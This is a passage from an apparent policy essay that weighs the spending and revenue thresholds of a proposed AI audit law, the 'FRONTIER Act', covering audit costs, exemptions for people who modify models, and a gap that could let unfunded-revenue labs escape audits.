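The argument for exempting people who modify models is fairly strong, provided the law covers whoever released the original weights. Someone who removes a model's refusals mostly exposes abilities it already had. Adding a new and dangerous ability takes expertise and good data, which few volunteers have. If an auditor tests the original model with its safeguards removed, one audit covers much of the danger from thousands of later versions. The argument fails when the original publisher is below the law's threshold, or is abroad and ignores the law.

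Cost is a weaker justification for thresholds as high as these. At the $200,000 assumed earlier, three yearly audits would cost $600,000, or 0.06% of the $1 billion a developer must spend over three years to qualify as large. A company that spent $100 million over the same period would pay 0.6%, which it could afford, yet the FRONTIER Act exempts it. A volunteer with $50,000 could not pay for even one audit, but a lower threshold could cover that company and still exempt volunteers. The shortage of qualified auditors is a better reason to begin with the largest labs, but it should ease as more people enter the field.

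Revenue thresholds create another gap. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* pointed out that the June draft would exempt a well-funded lab that had not started selling anything, such as Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence. The July text has the same gap because a developer must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds. A lab that had spent $2 billion and earned nothing would avoid the yearly audit. Anthropic's proposal would cover that lab if it spent more than $1 billion a year on research, because meeting either threshold is enough.
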